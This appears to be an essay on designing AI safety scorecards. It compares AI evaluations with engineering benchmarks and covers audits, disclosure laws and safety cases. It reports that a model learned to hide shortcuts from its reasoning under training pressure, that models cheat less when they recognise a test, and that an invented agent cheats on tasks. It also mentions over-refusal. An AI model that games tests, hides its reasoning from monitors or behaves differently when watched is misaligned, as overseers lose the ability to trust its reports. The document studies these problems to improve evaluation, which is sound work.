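Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

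If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

The run was small, and Google released no model from it. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

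A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and the second may be easier to learn. If the model learns to mention them less, its written reasoning becomes less useful for oversight, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Similarly, if a scorecard gave a better grade to models that rarely mentioned tests, a developer could train its model to stop mentioning them. The grade would improve even if the model recognised tests as often as before, and testers would lose one of their few ways of detecting that recognition.

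Developers can still use the reasoning to investigate a problem and fix its cause, such as a training task that rewards shortcuts. This is safer than penalising the words themselves, although repeatedly changing the training until the remarks disappear could have the same effect.

### Tests built from real use

A model has less reason to behave differently in a test that closely resembles ordinary use. In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed building tests from real conversations. The tester removes the last answer from a conversation and has a new model write a replacement. The user's questions are real, so they lack the strange details that often show a scenario is invented.

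But the earlier answers still come from another model. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's conversations and found that all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing up to nine of the most recent messages did not remove the effect. A scorecard built from one company's conversations could therefore seem more realistic than one built from another's.

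Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested. This makes each test more realistic, but it means rival companies' models are tested on different conversations. Testers would have to check that the conversations were equally difficult, or publish results from both a shared set and a separate set for each company.

Real conversations also contain few examples of the most serious dangers. For agents, testers have to recreate the files and software the original agent used, and AIAIAI.FYI points out that inconsistencies can reveal the test. Developers have by far the most conversations, so an independent scorecard would need their help, public collections or volunteers.

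In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) instead proposes that developers remove details of specific tests from training text. This might make tests harder to recognise, but Cam says the argument still relies heavily on intuition. Removing these details would also not help when a scenario is obviously artificial even to a model that has never read about it.

### Checks on models in ordinary use

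Fuel meters and roadside sensors measure cars when no test is taking place. An AI developer could similarly have an automated judge read a random sample of real conversations, and publish only the totals. An outside auditor could check the sampling and the judge without publishing anyone's messages.

Mistakes by the judge make this difficult for rare harms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and the judge catches all of these but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag about 1,100, of which only 100 would be harmful. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find the harmful ones, so users would lose some privacy. People could read only conversations from users who had agreed to this, but users with harmful intentions would be less likely to agree.

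Companies have different customers, so their figures would also be hard to compare. A model popular with programmers will receive different requests from one that teenagers use for companionship. The figures would be more useful for comparing a model's behaviour in real use with its behaviour in tests on similar requests. A large difference would suggest that the test score was unreliable, even if nobody knew the cause.

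### Publishing recognition rates beside scores

Li and colleagues argue that testers should routinely measure evaluation awareness alongside safety. A reader could then give less weight to a low cheating rate from a test that models easily recognised. But the reader can't work out how much to adjust the score from a recognition rate alone, because some models recognise tests without behaving differently.

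Testers could add a direct check by running some tasks with and without a sentence saying that the task is a test, as peralice did. By the formula used earlier for comparing two cheating rates, detecting a fall from 34% to 7% takes about 31 independent runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 57% to 53% takes about 2,400, so the check needs few runs only when the effect is large.

If the extra sentence changes nothing, the model may behave consistently, or it may have recognised the test both times. Testers would need evidence from inside the model or from ordinary use to tell which is true, and for most leading models only the developer can provide it.

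## What the cases imply for the design of an AI safety scorecard

The engineering scores and the AI scorecards differ in who did the measuring, what they tested and whether anyone compared the results with ordinary use.

| Case | What it measured | Who measured, and who paid | What they tested | Check against ordinary use | What improved | Gaming or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish duty | Work per bushel of coal | The Lean family, paid by mine owners | Engines at work | Built in | Fuel efficiency | Shortened strokes, slightly; repairs |
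| Old European fuel test | CO2 on rollers | Test facilities, paid by carmakers | Cars that carmakers had prepared | Only by outsiders | Official figures, and road fuel use by much less | Test preparation, mostly within the rules |
| Diesel emissions tests | NOx on rollers | Mostly carmakers, at their own expense | Cars and engines before sale | Only by outsiders until road tests became law | NOx on the road, once road tests began | Defeat devices |
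| Crash ratings | Risk of injury | NHTSA, paid by taxpayers; IIHS, paid by insurers | Cars, usually bought from dealers | Records of deaths and injuries | Survival in crashes | The untested side; pedestrians |
| SPEC | Speed on a set of programs | Computer makers, at their own expense | Machines and compilers that customers can obtain | None | Compilers and processors | Compilers tuned to one program |
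| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | Unpaid users | Versions that developers submit | Partial, since users choose the requests | Appeal to voters | Private trials of many versions |
| Scorecards of AI companies | Practices and disclosure | Non-profits and universities | Documents and survey answers | None | Disclosure, sometimes briefly | Promises that may not match practice |
| Tests of AI models | Rates of harmful behaviour | Non-profits, startups, governments and developers | Models, often without the full product | Rare | Too early to tell | Over-refusal; better behaviour in recognised tests |

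Engineers improved what the scores measured and often neglected what the scores left out, such as engine repairs and pedestrians. Outsiders mostly discovered the problems by measuring something else, such as fuel purchases or exhaust on the road. Repeating the official test exposed the problems at Hyundai and Kia, but it would not have exposed those at Volkswagen.

The cases differ most in whom a misleading score harms. Cornish mine owners and people in badly designed cars bore much of the harm themselves, whereas the harm from NOx fell mostly on strangers. AI models can harm both their users and strangers. A customer whose agent deletes files has a reason to switch to a safer one, but has little reason to switch because the model would help a stranger build a weapon. A ranking may therefore reduce accidents without reducing misuse much.

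The eight cases differ in so many ways that we cannot isolate the effect of any one feature by comparing them. The evidence for the principles below therefore comes mainly from what happened within a case when someone changed the test, the tester or the rules.

### What to measure and how to report it

A scorecard should use a unit close to the harm. Owners could check duty against their coal bills, and NHTSA's stars stand for a chance of serious injury, but a C+ in the AI Safety Index has no fixed meaning. A good unit is not enough, since engineers damaged their engines to raise duty. Good units are also hard to find for rare disasters. FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak is a reasonable substitute, but it measures the attacker's effort rather than the damage that follows.

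Publishers should show several measures separately, because in an average like the Center for AI Safety's, good scores on some measures can offset a dangerous weakness on another. The main counter-example to separate reporting is Euro NCAP's pedestrian rating, which carmakers largely neglected when it was shown separately. A scorecard can show every measure alongside an overall grade, and withhold the top grade from any product that falls below a minimum on any measure. This makes the page more complicated, and journalists may calculate their own average if the publisher does not supply one.

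Each result also needs an error range. Without one, readers will treat cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% as different, although only a very large test could show that they differ. Crash ratings have predicted deaths without error ranges, probably because cars differed so much, but the best AI models often differ by less. Error ranges will produce many ties, which make a scorecard less interesting to the press. Narrower ranges would produce fewer ties, but halving the width of a range takes about four times as many runs.

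### Who measures, and what they test

Testers should not depend on the companies they test. Carmakers paid the facilities that ran Europe's old fuel test, whereas the insurers who fund IIHS benefit when fewer people get hurt. SPEC shows that companies can measure their own products fairly well if they have to disclose their methods and rivals can repeat the test, although SPEC was slow to catch that Intel had tuned its compiler to the benchmark.

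If AI companies pay for independent testing, they should not also choose the tester. The Cornish engineer William West moved his engines to a rival reporter when he disliked the first reporter's figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also proposes disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies.

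Testers should buy the released product as an ordinary customer would. When companies choose the sample, it can differ from what customers get, as with Meta's experimental Llama 4 and the carefully prepared cars in the old fuel test. The case of the basic Renault Modus suggests testing the cheapest version too, since it may have fewer protections.

However, a purchased product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Testers also cannot begin until the product is on sale, and request limits can leave them with too few runs. A scorecard therefore also needs a test of dangerous abilities before release, with the safeguards off, which requires the company's cooperation.

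Some test items should be secret, like the side of the roof that IIHS picks, and testers should replace them regularly. But secrecy does not prevent evaluation awareness, and it stops outsiders from finding badly written items. Testers also have to keep paying for new items.

Comparing scores with incidents in ordinary use can catch problems that a secret test misses. Crash ratings deserve trust largely because researchers compared them with deaths on the road. But a comparison achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The ICCT began publishing the gap between official and real fuel use in 2012, and Europe did not start replacing the test until 2017. For AI, such a comparison also means users give up some privacy, and it depends on developers, who hold most of the records.

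### Names, dates and penalties

Scorecards should name the products. Cornish engineers won work through their published results, which members of the Manchester Steam Users' Association could not do because they were anonymous. The UK AI Security Institute is a partial counter-example, since it rarely ranks companies and may get better access as a result. A tester could keep results anonymous until the product goes on sale and then publish the name.

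Every result needs a version, a date and an expiry date. The Fiat Punto's five stars from 2005 were badly out of date by 2017, and an AI rating can go out of date within months. But the Leans measured engines with much the same formula for decades, so historians can follow the engines' progress. Retiring results makes comparisons over long periods harder, and somebody has to pay for the new tests.

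Companies also need to lose something if they cheat. American regulators could fine Hyundai and keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market, whereas SPEC can only refuse or annotate a result. The Cornish reports had no fines either, yet their errors were modest, probably because the owners could check their own coal bills. A scorecard's publisher has roughly SPEC's powers and could punish an honest mistake by using them, so it should let a company reply before removing its result.

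### Where the principles conflict

Keeping test items secret helps prevent developers from tuning their models to the test, but readers still need to know what the test measures. STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks for one sample question and answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) argues that publishing a single example preserves many of the benefits of secrecy. None of the three company reports it examined included one. Testers could also publish their full method and scoring rules, and release each item when they retire it.

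Regularly replacing a test's scenarios makes its results harder to compare over time. Suppose a test has 600 scenarios and the testers replace 150 each round. The 450 they keep show the trend, and the new ones help to show whether it is real. If a model cheats on 3% of the old scenarios and 9% of the new ones, its developer may have tuned it to the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. The testers can check by running a model that came out before they wrote either set. If that model also cheats more on the new scenarios, the new scenarios are probably harder. This check works only if companies keep old models available to testers.

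Detailed results can be dangerous because a full record of a successful jailbreak helps criminals copy it as well as helping the developer fix it. Testers can publish the success rate, send the details to the developer and let a second tester confirm them. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has a useful rule for what they leave out. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that redacts a required document must describe what sort of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. METR went further by saying whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

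A ranking encourages the leading companies to improve further, and a minimum standard encourages the weakest ones. Minimum standards are more important for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use the capable model with the weakest safeguards. But a company can stop improving once it passes. For harms that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, ranking the companies that pass gives them a reason to keep improving.

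Models that companies use only internally are the hardest to score, because no customer can buy them. A company could improve its place on a scorecard by using its most dangerous model only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A scorecard could not rank models that the public knows almost nothing about, but it could record whether an outside assessor had examined a company's internal models, when, and with what access.

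### A complete entry for an invented model

Larch 3.2 is an invented AI agent that works with files and answers questions. The ranges in its entry are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Larch 3.2, build of 19 October 2026 |
| How testers obtained it | Ordinary paid account, opened without telling the company |
| Test dates | 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Settings | Default reasoning effort and hidden instructions; file tools, web search and all filters on |
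| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 18 of 600 scenarios, one run each: 3.0% (1.9% to 4.7%) |
| Old and new scenarios | Old: 13 of 450 (2.9%). New: 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| Same tasks, with a sentence saying they are a test | 3 of 600: 0.5% (0.2% to 1.5%) |
| Harmful requests answered | 22 of 400, with up to ten automated attempts each: 5.5% (3.7% to 8.2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 41 of 1,000 on the same subjects: 4.1% (3.0% to 5.5%) |
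| Check on the automatic judge | People confirmed all 18 reported cases of cheating, and found no missed cases in 200 of the other 582 runs |
| Field check | Cheating in 208 of 4,000 real sessions on similar tasks: 5.2% (4.6% to 5.9%) |
| Minimum standard for misuse | Met: the whole range is below 10% |
| Minimum standard for cheating | Not met: the range must be below 5% both in the test and in the field |
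| Not tested | Abilities without safeguards; models used only inside the company |
| Expiry | 13 May 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, hidden instructions, tools or filters, or if a serious incident occurs |

Larch passes the cheating standard in the test, but in the field check its rate in real sessions is 2.2 percentage points higher, with a range of 0.7 to 3.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The run with the added sentence suggests that Larch behaves better when it recognises a test. Customers' tasks may also be harder than the scenarios. Either way, the company should not advertise 3.0% as the rate customers can expect.

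The similar results on old and new scenarios give no sign that the company tuned Larch to the old ones, although 150 new scenarios are too few to rule it out. A rival that cheated in 12 of the 600 scenarios should share Larch's rank on the test, because a difference of six cases could easily be luck.

The judge adds uncertainty that the printed range does not include. Finding no missed cases in 200 runs is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200), which would mean up to nine more cases among the 582.

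The scorecard reports the refusal rate for harmless requests next to the misuse rate so that readers can spot over-refusal. If the next version of the model answered only 2% of harmful requests but refused 15% of harmless ones, a nurse asking about drug doses might reasonably prefer the old version.

The field check is the hardest part of the entry to produce. An outside auditor would have to draw the 4,000 sessions at random from users who had agreed to take part, and those users may not be typical. If a company refused the check, the scorecard should print "not checked" and treat the standard as not met. Otherwise companies with something to hide would do better by refusing.

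### Proposals for audits and standard reports

Several recent proposals would supply parts of such an entry. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify AI companies' safety claims using confidential material such as training records and interviews with staff. Their four assurance levels indicate how far a conclusion relies on the company's own word. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

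An assurance level would be useful next to an error range, because the range can be narrow even when a company has misled its testers. Audits can also cover security and internal models, which product tests miss. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, and Larch's expiry rule follows the same idea.

But an audit examines one company in depth and may not produce results that readers can compare across companies. Audits could also become a formality, so the proposal includes a body to accredit and discipline auditors. Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became common. That is a reason to look carefully at who would run this body, though people with auditing experience are also the most likely to know what it needs.

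Charnock and colleagues divide outside testers' access into three levels. Testers at the lowest level can only send requests and read the answers. Those at the next level can see some of the model's internal data, and those at the highest can examine and retrain the whole model. Testers also need time, and two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Printing the access level and the number of days on the scorecard would help readers judge a report in which testers found nothing wrong.

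Developers and testers publish results in incompatible forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that addresses this by collecting published results and flagging missing information. The system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

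Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. This is a reason to distrust small differences between scores from different sources. Different settings could explain many of the disagreements, and few results had a second report to compare, so the 51.9% figure is not an estimate of how many published scores are wrong.

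The cards make problems easier to find but do not correct them. SPEC's disclosure rules let it trace the results affected by Intel's compiler, and similar disclosures for AI would let testers find every result that relied on a faulty judge or a leaked set of questions.

STREAM goes into more detail on a narrower subject. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the number of runs, the error range and a comparison with human experts. Reed and colleagues applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found seven criteria that none of the reports adequately met, including a statement of what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

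They also found a case in which the question format hid a real change. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version in which each question had one correct choice. When the test's makers asked for every correct choice, which is much harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that this dangerous ability had stopped growing.

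### Disclosure law in California and the European Union

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that gamed a test of weapons-related abilities and then advertised the score might break the law.

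Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports will be of little use for a scorecard's field check. The definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so an agent that deletes a customer's files would not normally count. The state will produce a yearly summary from 2027, but it will not name the companies.

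ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for lacking a strong requirement for outside verification. States have since begun to address this. In July 2026 Illinois required annual independent audits of major frontier developers, and in September California passed two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of auditors, due by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law, so they may not help a buyer compare products.

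A software trade group objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. Different rules in each state could indeed leave companies preparing several reports that nobody can compare. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a first step. It recommends stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller information on serious incidents.

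The European Union collects more detail but makes less of it public. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, who send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the provider's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Providers normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with a version number and a list of changes.

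According to DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), EU disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California's reports are public. A scorecard needs both kinds of disclosure. Without revealing anything dangerous, regulators could publish each named model's version, the date of its latest report and whether an outside evaluator had tested it.

The EU also has penalties that a private scorecard lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

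It is too early to know how well the EU will use these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who guided the AI Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That was in July, before the new powers took effect.

### Why safety engineers want an argument

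Some safety engineers would regard even a complete entry like Larch's as the wrong sort of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their work with critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, because that is where harm occurs. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but they certify software only as part of a particular aircraft. Similarly, a model that is safe enough to summarise news may not be safe enough to adjust a patient's medicine.

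Engineers of critical systems first work out what could go wrong, then write requirements to prevent it, and finally check that the system meets those requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in this last check. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A benchmark mainly checks whether a model meets a requirement that somebody has already thought of.

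Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about 3 million independent runs without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, provides only weak assurance.

They prefer an assurance case, often called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes between arguments that the system is unable to cause harm, that controls will prevent it from causing harm, and that there is good reason to trust its behaviour.

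Scorecards can provide evidence for all of these arguments, but each needs a different test. To argue that a model is unable to help with a weapon, a company needs to show that the model does poorly with its safeguards off, even when testers make a serious effort to get good results. An argument about controls can be supported by jailbreak results for the finished product. An argument from trust needs evidence that the model behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests, and Larch's results contradict that claim.

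Suppose a hospital wants to let Larch organise its records and claims that the agent will almost never permanently destroy a file. The field check puts cheating at up to 5.9% of similar tasks. If every case damaged a file and a separate backup restored 99% of them, the hospital would lose files in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks (0.059 × 0.01). Writing out the argument shows that the hospital's tasks must also resemble those in the field check and that the agent must not be able to alter the backup. A scorecard can't determine whether 6 in 10,000 is acceptable, so the hospital must decide that itself.

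Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their method is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the developer does not know where customers will use them. The developer could instead supply claims and test results that customers build into their own arguments. A scorecard with dated versions and stated settings would make those results easier to reuse.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, since good ones are hard to write and to review. A company also writes the argument for its own product and can leave out unfavorable evidence. Such omissions are easier to notice when every company takes the same tests. A scorecard could also print an independent reviewer's verdict on each company's argument beside the test results. One example of such a verdict is METR's finding that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately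 support its conclusion about automated research.
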